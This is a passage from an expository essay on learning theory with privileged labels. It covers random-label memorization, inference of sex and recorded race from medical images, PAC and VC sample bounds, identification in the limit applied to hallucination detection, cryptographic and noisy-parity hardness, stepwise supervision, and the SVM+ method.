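| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10, real | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR10, random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet, real | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the real ones. The networks also fit labels attached to pure noise instead of pictures. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR10 as they cropped it, 2n + d is about 102,000, and their network had 1.6 million weights.

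They also randomized only some of the labels. As long as some labels remain real, the true class is still the most probable label for an image, so the best possible predictor would pick the same class as before. But the networks fitted the randomized labels perfectly, and their test error rose steadily as the share of randomized labels grew.

A network that can fit a million coin tosses is not effectively restricted to fairly simple functions, either by what it can represent or by regularization. These results undermine the usual explanation of why networks work on new cases, which relied on such a restriction. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that the learning algorithm generalizes well without a simple class of functions to choose from. So a network that can memorize its training data can still learn a rule, but a perfect training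 score is no evidence that it has.

Networks can also learn about the inputs while memorizing random labels, so memorizing is less like storing a list than the coin example suggests. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained first on CIFAR10 images with random labels and then on fresh images from the same collection. The first stage helped under some conditions and hurt under others, when the later layers had become too specialized. The networks carried over knowledge of how the images vary. This is consistent with the limit, because a network can learn about X from X alone, and random labels add no information about the real classes.

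It is much easier to show that X contains information than to show that it does not. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the real CIFAR10 labels, a plainer kind of network also reached 100 per cent accuracy in training but only about 52 per cent on new images, while the better network reached 86 per cent with the same images and labels. Anyone who had tried only the plainer network might have concluded that the images were ambiguous. A network's error rate on new cases gives an upper bound on the Bayes error but no lower bound.

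### Sex in retinal photographs

Human learners, even experts, can fail on inputs that contain plenty of information. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experimental evidence that ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph at better than chance. But the patient's record includes their sex, so it can supply a privileged label.

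In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Most of the patients came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. The team tested the networks on 12,026 other Biobank patients and 999 other EyePACS patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups.

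The same photographs gave very different results for other labels:

| Label | Result on new patients | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 0.50 for guessing |
| Smoking | AUC 0.71 | 0.50 for guessing |
| Age (Biobank) | off by 3.26 years on average | 7.06 years if always guessing the mean |
| HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar | off by 1.39 points on average | 1.67 points if always guessing the mean |

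A laboratory measured HbA1c, so this label was probably more reliable than patients' own reports of smoking. Yet the network's predictions explained only 9 per cent of the variation in HbA1c. The retina most likely shows little about a patient's blood sugar, although a better learner might find more.

Researchers are less sure what the network uses to tell the sexes apart. Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions that mattered for each prediction, and ophthalmologists reviewed 100 images without knowing which prediction each one was for. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller, weaker networks than the one that scored 0.97, so they are only indirect evidence of what that network uses.

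Delavari and colleagues studied patients with diabetic retinopathy, which damages the blood vessels of the retina. They selected 2,967 images so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, disease severity and HbA1c, which makes it unlikely that the networks inferred sex from one of these. The two networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. These lower figures are not evidence that the photographs hold less information, because the networks were trained on only 2,071 images, compared with well over a million for Poplin and colleagues. The heatmaps highlighted the macula, the central part of the retina, in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. As the team points out, such maps show which regions a network uses but not what it detects there.

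Their method also shows that preprocessing can help a learner without violating the data-processing inequality. They flipped every right-eye photograph to look like a left eye, having found earlier that this improves sex classification. Flipping adds no information about sex and leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged, but it helps a real network get closer to that limit by removing a difference the network would otherwise have to learn to ignore.

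Measuring features by hand recovers part of the signal. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) used 42 measurements of colour, vessel angles and disc shape from 1,653 healthy eyes on the Japanese island of Kumejima. A regression on these measurements identified sex correctly 80.4 per cent of the time. The women's optic discs were more oval, their vessels ran closer to the centre of vision, and the area around the disc was greener. The method works less well on children, and Yamashita and colleagues think this may point to a role for sex hormones.

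They compare their 80.4 per cent with "97%" for neural networks and conclude that the measurements may not fully capture the difference. The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison mixes two scales, because Poplin and colleagues' 0.97 is an AUC, not an accuracy. If the network's scores for men and for women followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 would mean about 91 per cent correct. The unexplained gap would then be about 10 percentage points instead of 17. The two groups of patients also differ.

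*Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*, from May 2026, provides independent evidence that the anatomy differs. It reports that women's maculas are thinner than men's, even after adjusting for eye length. A photograph does not measure thickness directly, so whether the networks detect the difference is an open question.

### Recorded race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify a patient's race from medical images, using patients' self-reported race as the label. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists widely believe that it is almost impossible to tell a patient's race from such images. The result is more surprising because the researchers treat race as a social, political and legal category,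 not a biological one.

In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested networks across three American collections of chest X-rays. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another scored between 0.89 and 0.98, so quirks of a single hospital cannot be the whole explanation.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested the obvious candidates for the signal. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnosis and body build together reached 0.65, compared with over 0.95 for the image networks. When the researchers dimmed the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

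Damaging the images reduced the networks' performance surprisingly little. In the earlier version, blanking out any one ninth of the X-ray left an AUC of at least 0.90, and a network that saw only one ninth scored between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on which ninth. Some networks did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature that accounted for the result.

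Later work has found more of the signal in the way hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews earlier findings that the position from which the X-ray is taken contributes a good deal, and that race can be predicted from just a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey, which discards every shape in the image.

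Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, go further and attribute the ability largely to non-biological differences. Their system describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. They gave it X-rays that a network had confidently classified as showing White or Asian patients. The differences it reported included where the tips of tubes and implanted ports lay, and it described the Asian patients' lungs as normal more often.

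The evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion. The network was right only about 75 per cent of the time, the analysis covered one pair of groups, and nobody removed the tubes to see whether the network's accuracy fell. A system that describes differences in radiologists' terms would also tend to miss a faint shift in grey levels. The system's top answer was right 47 per cent of the time on its own benchmark.

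Evidence from other kinds of scan is mixed. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that networks predicted race very accurately from a single image and relied mostly on areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the image and fell when they cropped tightly around the heart. The networks may therefore have used both the patient's anatomy and traces of the imaging process. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that predictions of age and sex stayed accurate at other institutions but predictions of race did not, and that the race predictions seemed to depend on other patient characteristics.

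The X-rays clearly contain information about recorded race, and the signal probably comes from a mix of sources that varies with the kind of scan. The source matters because f*(x) and the Bayes error are defined for a particular population of cases. If part of the signal comes from how a hospital positions its patients, a hospital with a different routine has a different P(Y | X), and the best possible predictor for the first hospital is not the best for the second.

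Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose disease, froze them, and trained a final layer to predict race from the features they computed. The AUC was only 0.64. Training for diagnosis had presumably discarded most of the information about race, or left it in a form that the final layer could not use. A later layer cannot restore information that earlier layers have discarded. An expert who sees nothing in a scan may likewise have learned to look for disease and ignore the rest.

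### What is left of the smuggling objection

The smuggling objection was that the trainer supplied every right answer a learner gives. For a new retinal photograph, the network has only the pixels and its trained weights. The trainer's labels helped form the rule in those weights, so the trainer's past knowledge does matter. But neither the weights nor the pixels contain the new patient's record, so a clerk who enters the wrong sex in that record changes Z without changing the network's output.

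In the one-sensor example, 260 of 1,000 cases set off an alarm, and the trainer knows which 80 of those alarms are real. The detector gives every alarm the same 31 per cent probability of being real, because it learned how often alarms are real but has no access to what the trainer knows about each one. If a detector can separate new cases that are indistinguishable from X alone, it must be receiving some information about Z, and it will lose that ability when the trainer leaves.

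## How many labels, which labels and how much computation

Even when the input X determines the answer, a learner still has to pick the right rule from many candidates, with limited labels and computing time. The standard theory of this problem goes back to a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant, which introduced "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A PAC learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule whose error rate on new cases is at most ε (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). It needs the error allowance ε because some cases are so rare that it may never see them in training, and the failure probability δ because bad luck may give it an unrepresentative set of examples.

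### How many labels are enough

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of |H| yes-or-no rules, one of which agrees with every label the trainer would ever give. The learner receives n independent labelled cases and picks any rule that matches them all. The following number of labels is enough:

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

To see why, call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule matches one random label with probability below 1 − ε, so it matches all n labels with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them matches all n labels is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

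A detector with 20 yes-or-no settings can express 2^20 rules, or about a million. It needs (13.86 + 3.00) / 0.01, or about 1,690, labels to reach an error rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Doubling the number of rules adds only 69 labels, but halving the acceptable error rate doubles the total.

Privileged labels often break the assumption that some rule fits them all, since scans with identical pixels can have different biopsy results. The learner then has to settle for the rule with the lowest training error, and the sufficient number becomes

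n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ)

Here ε is how much worse the chosen rule may be than the best rule in H. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent observations is far from its expected value. For a single rule, the chance that training error and true error differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Multiplying by |H| bounds the chance that this happens for any rule in H. If every rule's training error is within ε/2 of its true error, the rule with the lowest training error has a true error at most ε above the lowest in H.

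With the same million rules, ε and δ, this comes to about 351,000 labels, roughly 200 times as many. When every rule makes mistakes, the learner can't discard a rule after a single mistake, as it could if one rule were perfect. It has to compare error rates, and telling a rate of 31 per cent from one of 30 takes thousands of cases.

The trainer may have excellent grounds for each label, but to the learner the labels look like noise. A machine could replace the pathologist and label each scan x "cancer" at random with probability f*(x), the rate at which scans of that kind turn out to show cancer. If the cases are independent, the pairs of scans and labels would have exactly the same distribution as before, so no learner that sees only those pairs could tell the machine from the pathologist. Showing the learner Z during training can sometimes bring the number of labels needed back down towards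 the smaller figure.

Both formulas give sample sizes that are sufficient but may be larger than a learner needs. The proofs add up every rule's chance of misleading the learner, which overcounts because similar rules tend to fail on the same samples. The overestimate is very large for large networks. If each of the 1.6 million weights in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR10 network takes 32 bits, the network can express 2^51,200,000 rules, and the formula for a perfect fit requires about 250 million labels to guarantee an error rate of 14 per cent, which the network achieved with 50,000.

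The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a better measure than the number of rules. It is the largest number of cases that the rules in H can label in every possible way, and it works even for infinite sets of rules. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097, whatever the precision of its weights. Servedio notes that the VC dimension determines the number of examples a PAC learner needs, up to constant factors. But PAC learning requires success on any distribution of cases, and a helpful distribution may require far fewer examples.

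The n in these formulas also counts independent cases, so repeated samples from one donor add little. Elliker and colleagues had 50 cancer samples. With 50 independent labels, an acceptable error rate of 25 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the formula for a perfect fit covers a choice among only about 13,000 rules, which is presumably far fewer than the number of ways a dog can tell smells apart.

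### Learning from correct examples alone

So far the learner has received both positive and negative labels. In some problems, positive labels are much easier to collect. For example, an encyclopedia supplies plenty of true statements, but someone has to find and mark false ones.

E. Mark Gold studied the extreme case in 1967. One of his motivations, according to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), was that children hear many valid sentences but few examples of invalid ones. In his model, a language is a set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. An opponent secretly picks one of them, K, and presents its members one at a time. The opponent may choose any order and repeat members, but every member must eventually appear. After each string, the learner guesses which language the opponent picked. The learner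 identifies K in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It never sees a string marked as outside K, and nobody tells it whether a guess was right.

This is impossible even for some very simple collections. Let the candidates be {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive integers. The opponent repeats 1 until the learner guesses {1}, which it must eventually do because {1} may be the answer. The opponent then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. Every positive integer eventually appears, so the correct answer is the infinite set, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often. A learner that always guesses the infinite set also fails, because it never corrects itself if the answer is {1, 2}.

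In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify. Each language L needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members such that no candidate strictly smaller than L contains them all. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess L without risking that the true language is a smaller candidate. The learner must also have a way of finding the tell-tales. In Gold's example, the set of all positive integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers fits inside some {1, …, n}. Most interesting collections fail Angluin's test. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) points out that even the regular languages fail it, although a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize any one of them.

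### Can a detector learn what a hallucination is?

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to language models that produce fluent but false statements. K is now the set of all true statements, and each candidate on the list describes a way the world might be. G is the set of statements the language model produces, and the model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether any statement is in G. Its verdict on whether the model hallucinates must eventually become correct and stay correct.

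Their illustration uses numbers in place of statements, and the candidate Lᵢ is the set of multiples of i. Suppose the truth is L₂, the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, because they are all even, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because 3 is odd. A detector cannot tell whether a model hallucinates by discarding every candidate that an example contradicts, because no example contradicts L₁, the set of all positive integers.

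Karbasi and colleagues also say that no detector exists for this collection, which seems to be a mistake. If the set is the multiples of i, the smallest number shown so far will eventually be i and stay i, so a learner can identify the set. The number i alone is a tell-tale for the set, because every candidate that contains i contains all its multiples.

Gold's collection does rule out a detector. Suppose the model produces every positive integer. It hallucinates if the truth is {1, …, n} but not if the truth is the set of all positive integers. The opponent repeats 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, then adds 2 and waits for another report, and so on. The detector reports hallucinations infinitely often, although every number the model produces turns out to be true.

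The first theorem of Karbasi and colleagues generalizes this. For any countable collection of languages, a detector that is given only correct examples exists exactly when a learner can identify those languages in the limit. The proof shows how to build either one from the other.

1. Suppose we have a learner that can identify K. The detector runs it and treats its current guess as the truth. At step t, it goes through the first t statements in a fixed list of all possible statements, and reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guess. Eventually the guess settles on K. If the model hallucinates, the first false statement that it produces also comes up on the list, and the verdict is correct from then on.

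2. Suppose instead that we have a detector. At step t, the learner takes the first t candidates and drops any that lack a statement it has been shown. It then treats each remaining candidate as if it were a language model's output and asks the detector whether it hallucinates. The learner guesses the first candidate that passes. A candidate that lacks part of K eventually drops out, and one that contains K and something more eventually fails the detector's test. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so the guess eventually settles on K.

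Their second theorem adds negative labels. An expert goes through every possible statement, true and false, and marks each one correctly. With these labels, a detector exists for every countable collection. The proof is much simpler. Whenever the expert marks a statement as false, the detector checks whether the language model produces it, and reports a hallucination if so. If the model produces any false statement, the expert will eventually reach one and the detector will report it. If the model produces none, the detector never reports a hallucination.

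Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. Together, the theorems show that negative examples can make a task possible when positive examples alone do not. But the detector in the second proof only looks up errors the expert has already marked and learns nothing general about truth, so the smuggling objection applies to it. A more useful detector is also possible in principle. A learner can guess the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of K will eventually disagree with a label, so the learner ends up with K and can judge statements the expert has not reached.

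The theorems leave out much of what matters in practice. They put no limit on how many labels the detector needs or how long it takes. They don't include prompts, so a statement is true or false regardless of the question. The detector also only has to decide whether a model ever hallucinates, while users want to know which statements are false. Every current language model makes some false statements, so a detector that always answers "yes" would be right about every current model.

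The labels must also be free of errors. If the expert marks one true statement as false and the model produces it, the look-up detector will flag the model forever. Identification can still succeed with some mistakes in the examples. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) reviews earlier work that extended Gold's model to infinitely many errors, if the errors are sparse enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy negative labels as an open question for detection.

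### Weaker goals and richer examples

Later work has mostly changed the task or the examples. One change lets the learner give a short list of guesses that must eventually always include K. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, cite a theorem that lists of k guesses are enough exactly when the collection is a union of k collections that are each identifiable with single guesses. Two guesses are enough in Gold's example. The learner always guesses the set of all positive integers and {1, …, m}, where m is the largest number seen so far, but it never finds out which of the two is right.

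Extra information attached to correct examples can remove the ambiguity. In the same paper, Charikar and colleagues attach a "trace" to each string, which gives one colour for each prefix of the string. In Gold's example, colouring every number blue if the true set is infinite and red if it is finite would be enough. For languages written in an alphabet of k symbols, k + 1 colours are enough to make any countable collection identifiable. By the first half of Karbasi and colleagues' proof, a learner that can identify K can also detect hallucinations without any negative examples.

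Whoever adds the colours has to know K, so the colours pass on privileged information. Charikar and colleagues compare them to comments in computer code and the written steps of a proof. Their theorem shows that a well-designed colour code can be very small, but not that ordinary comments contain the right information. The learner also has to know which colouring goes with each candidate language.

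Producing true statements is easier than recognizing all of them. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, an algorithm that sees only correct examples can eventually produce only new, correct strings. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that a generator can stay inside a safe part of the language, whereas identifying the language requires finding its entire boundary. In this idealized setting, a language model could therefore stop hallucinating without anyone being able to confirm it from correct examples alone.

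That result also does not bound how many examples the generator needs. In *No Free Lunch*, Wu et al. (2025) find limits on learning a generator that does not hallucinate, even when the entire training set is truthful. They address this by restricting the possible facts to a class of finite VC dimension. This is again an assumption about the world that must come from outside the examples.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) allow a generator to keep making errors forever, as long as the error rate is limited. They show that for some uncountable collections, no generator can succeed with only finitely many errors, but one can succeed if its errors continue forever and become vanishingly rare. Karbasi and colleagues list as an open problem whether a detector could tell that a model's hallucination rate exceeds some threshold. Such a detector would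 be closer to what users need.

### Labels made with a secret key

The labels may contain all the information a learner needs and still be useless to it, because finding the rule would take too long. For example, suppose a trainer uses a pseudorandom function from cryptography, with a secret key of 128 random bits, to label each input x as 0 or 1. Anyone with the key can compute the labels quickly, but without it no efficient algorithm can tell them from labels assigned by coin toss, even if it can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

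No efficient learner can then do noticeably better than guessing. If one could, we could use it to tell the function from coin tosses by training it on some labels and testing it on new inputs. It would be right about half the time on a real table of coin tosses, so if it did noticeably better, we could conclude that the labels came from the function. Servedio notes that Valiant made this observation in 1984, when pseudorandom functions were new.

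X and the key determine these labels, unlike labels from a secret coin toss, so the Bayes error is zero for any given key. There are 2^128 possible keys. By the formula for a perfect fit, about 9,200 labels are enough for an error rate of 1 per cent, provided the learner finds a key that matches them all. Trying every key at a billion billion keys per second would take about 11 trillion years.

All this rests on the unproven assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if P = NP, a learner could quickly find a rule that matches its labels. P = NP means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) proves a converse for typical classes of circuits, that if learning is hard, then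 pseudorandom functions exist.

Michael Kearns and Valiant found hard learning problems in public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. Servedio explains their argument with a version of the RSA system. The trainer picks two secret primes p and q, each of which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and publishes N = pq. To encrypt x, anyone can compute

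y = x³ mod N

which is the remainder when x³ is divided by N. To decrypt y, the trainer computes

x = y^d mod N, where d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1) / 3

With the toy primes 5 and 11, N is 55 and d is 27. The message 7 encrypts to 13, because 7^3 = 343 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55. Decrypting 13 recovers the message, because 13^27 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to find d or decrypt messages from N alone.

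A trainer could try to teach decryption by giving the learner pairs of encrypted and original messages. But an eavesdropper can make such pairs alone, by choosing messages and encrypting them. If the pairs were enough to learn decryption efficiently, the eavesdropper could break the code. So if the code is secure, no efficient learner can learn to decrypt from labelled examples, however many the trainer gives.

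A rule need not be very complicated to be hard to learn. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) reports that Kearns and Valiant proved that finite automata, Boolean formulae and constant-depth threshold circuits are all hard to learn, assuming that RSA or similar systems are secure. A constant-depth threshold circuit is a simple neural network with a fixed number of layers. So even a small network can produce labels from which no efficient learner could recover its behaviour, even if the labels are plentiful and all correct. This is little evidence about detecting tumours or lies, because the proof relies on rules built from cryptography.

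To cover such simple classes, Kearns and Valiant added intermediate results to the input. Along with y, the learner receives y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all mod N. A much simpler circuit can then decrypt y by multiplying the right powers together. Decryption is still no easier to learn, because the learner could have computed those powers itself.

### Parity with and without noise

A parity rule is a simpler test case. The input is a string of n bits, and the trainer has a secret set of positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. The rule uses only addition, with 1 + 1 counting as 0.

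If the labels are all correct, the secret is easy to find. Write sᵢ = 1 if position i is in the secret set and 0 if it is not. Suppose that the input 110 has the label 1, 011 has the label 1 and 111 has the label 0. These give three equations:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the last gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the trainer uses positions 1 and 3. This procedure, called Gaussian elimination, takes a modern computer very little time with 1,000 positions.

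If a random 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, this method fails. Each addition combines the errors in the equations it uses, and a sum of 20 equations is right only 50.6 per cent of the time. If the learner picks 1,000 equations, the chance that all of them are correct is about 1 in 10^46. The best known algorithm for noisy parity takes time 2^O(n/log n), which is only slightly better than exponential. Servedio reports a common belief that no efficient algorithm exists.

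If the inputs are random, about 8,700 labels are still enough to identify the correct set of positions among 2^1,000 possibilities with 95 per cent confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, because the correct set agrees with about 90 per cent of the labels and every other set agrees with about half. But an almost correct set scores no better than a completely wrong one, so the learner can't tell when it is getting close.

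A trainer's hidden grounds for a label look like noise to the learner, so they may increase the computation needed as well as the number of labels. In a problem like parity, this noise can turn an easy search into one with no known efficient algorithm. Many other rules can still be learned efficiently from noisy labels. For example, Servedio describes an efficient algorithm for learning a linear threshold rule, the kind a probe uses for yes-or-no answers, when a fixed share of labels is wrong at random.

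That guarantee does not quite cover privileged labels, because hidden grounds make some inputs much more ambiguous than others. In the worst case, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear rule that is right on 51 per cent of a set of labelled examples, even if another linear rule is right on 99 per cent of them. Probes often do well in practice, presumably because language models' activations are not arranged to make probes fail.

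The trainer can sometimes make the search easier by labelling cases that the learner chooses. Suppose that a label depends on only three of 1,000 yes-or-no features. With random examples, no known method that works for every distribution is much faster than checking all 166 million sets of three. If the learner can choose cases, it can start with two that have different labels and change half of the features on which they differ in one of them to match the other. The new label shows which half contains a feature that matters, and repeating this about ten times is enough to find one. This method suits an experimenter, who can stage the chosen cases, but not a pathologist, who can label only biopsies from real patients.

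### Showing the steps

A trainer can also show the steps that led to an answer, but in the RSA example a single worked answer reveals the key. The trainer decrypts 13 by multiplying together some of the numbers 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31, each of which is the square of the one before (mod 55). If the trainer writes down the running product, 13, 52, 2, 7, the learner can compute the same squares and see that the trainer started with 13, multiplied by 4, skipped 16, and then multiplied by 36 and 31. The numbers used are 13 raised to the powers 1, 2, 8 and 16, and these exponents add up to 27, the secret d.

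The squares alone did not help, because the learner could already compute them. The running product does help because it depends on the secret.

The same approach works for noisy parity. Suppose the trainer uses 500 of 1,000 positions and reveals the running total after adding each one, starting with the first two, and each total is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The learner can find the first two positions by testing every pair, because the right pair agrees with about 90 per cent of the first totals and every other pair with about half. It can then find the third position by testing the remaining 998, and so on. An error in one total does not carry over into later ones. The table compares the three situations for random inputs of 1,000 bits, again with 95 per cent confidence or better.

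| What the trainer reveals | Examples that are enough | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer, always correct | about 1,010 | solve 1,000 linear equations |
| Final answer, 10% wrong | about 8,700 | no practical method known |
| Every running total, 10% wrong each | about 210 | test about 870,000 candidates |

Parity is hard for neural networks to learn even without noise, because they learn by gradual adjustment instead of Gaussian elimination. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a result that learners relying on statistical averages need a number of queries that grows at least as fast as d^k to find k secret positions among d. Revealing even one intermediate bit can reduce k. In the paper's task, this turns a parity of three bits into a parity of two, and the number of examples needed then grows only about as fast as the input length.

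*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a similar contrast holds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Gradient-based learners trained only on final answers need many updates to learn parity. If the trainer breaks the task into steps and supplies the correct earlier steps during training, a single update is enough.

Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) describe the general principle in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* and trace it to work by Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan in 1988. If one simple rule produces each step of a solution from everything written so far, and the trainer reveals the steps, each step becomes a separate labelled example of that rule. In their main case, the rule adds up recent bits with fixed weights and writes 1 if the total is not negative. An efficient learner can find the weights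 from complete solutions. Learning from only the final bit is cryptographically hard, although it would need only a modest number of labels.

Their own results concern solutions from several sources, such as textbooks and online forums. Suppose two sources always reach the same correct answer but take different steps. Learning can then remain cryptographically hard even if every solution is labeled with its source. The learner can imitate each source on the problems that source handled. But the pattern that determines which source handles which problems may be too hard to learn, so the learner may be unable to choose the right imitation for a new problem. It can give both answers, and one will usually be right, but it may have no efficient way to tell which.

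Mixing solutions from several sources without identifying the source of each can also make learning hard, even when a small set from one source would have been enough. Developers of language models often filter worked solutions and rewrite them in one style, and Joshi and colleagues think their results help explain why this matters. They also give an efficient algorithm for a learner that can choose problems based on what it has learned so far and ask the sources for solutions. The number of worked solutions it needs from each source does not grow as the target error rate shrinks.

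## Showing the learner the trainer's extra information

A trainer who writes out the steps of a solution gives the learner some of the information behind the answer. In 2009 Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed a general framework for this, called learning using privileged information. The learner trains on triples (xᵢ, zᵢ, yᵢ) instead of the usual pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where zᵢ is the extra information, but the final rule has to work from the input X alone.

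Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, describe a learner that predicts, before an operation, how the patient will be three weeks later. For past patients, Z can be the hospital's records of complications during surgery and symptoms in the two weeks after it. *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* gives an example from biology, in which X is a protein's amino acid sequence and Z is its three-dimensional structure. Paul Christiano's 2016 proposal to learn from side information was an early use of the idea in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

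Since the best possible predictor averages out Z, showing the learner Z during training cannot raise the highest accuracy that a rule using only X can reach. It might still help the learner reach that accuracy with fewer labels or less computation.

### Predicting which cases are hard

Vapnik and Vashist's method, SVM+, modifies the support vector machine (SVM), a standard way to learn a yes-or-no rule. An SVM labels the two classes +1 and −1, gives each case the score w·x + b, and predicts the class from the score's sign. In the simplest version, it looks for the smallest weights w that satisfy

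yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1

for every training case. Requiring 1 instead of 0 keeps the cases some distance from the boundary between the classes.

Often no rule can satisfy all these conditions. The SVM then allows each case a slack variable ξᵢ, the amount by which that case falls short, and minimizes

½|w|² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

where C sets the price of slack. For example, a cancer case (y = +1) with a score of 1.5 needs no slack, one with a score of 0.4 needs 0.6, and one with a score of −0.7 needs 1.7. If a case needs more than 1, the rule gets it wrong.

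The two sample-size formulas imply that the guaranteed gap between training error and true error shrinks in proportion to 1/n when some rule fits all n training cases, and to 1/√n otherwise. Vapnik and Izmailov estimate that a guarantee of the same order takes 320 examples in the first case and 100,000 in the second. They guess that the second case needs more examples because an ordinary SVM then has more unknowns to estimate, with n slacks as well as its weights.

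To test the guess, they imagine an all-knowing trainer who tells the learner how much slack the best available rule needs on each training case. The best rule satisfies every condition once the learner allows for these slacks. The learner can therefore discard any rule that breaks even one condition, just as it could if a perfect rule existed. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the learned rule satisfies

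error ≤ error of the best rule + O((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where d is the VC dimension of the rules. The trainer has not added anything to X. The learner has only found out which cases it should not bend its rule to fit, such as a tumour that looks exactly like healthy tissue.

No real trainer knows the slacks, so SVM+ predicts them from Z. It replaces each ξᵢ with a correcting function, v·zᵢ + c, and learns this function together with the classifier by minimizing

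½(|w|² + γ|v|²) + C Σ (v·zᵢ + c)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (v·zᵢ + c) and v·zᵢ + c ≥ 0

The constant γ limits how complicated the correcting function can be. The learner now estimates a few weights on Z instead of n separate slacks. For instance, if pathologists' reports mention poor staining for most of the hard images, one weight can allow for all of those images. After training, the learner discards v and c and classifies new cases by w·x + b.

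Michal Sharoni and Sivan Sabato cite a 2014 result showing that an ordinary SVM can always reproduce an SVM+ solution if each training case has a suitable weight. In SVM+, then, Z determines how much each case should count.

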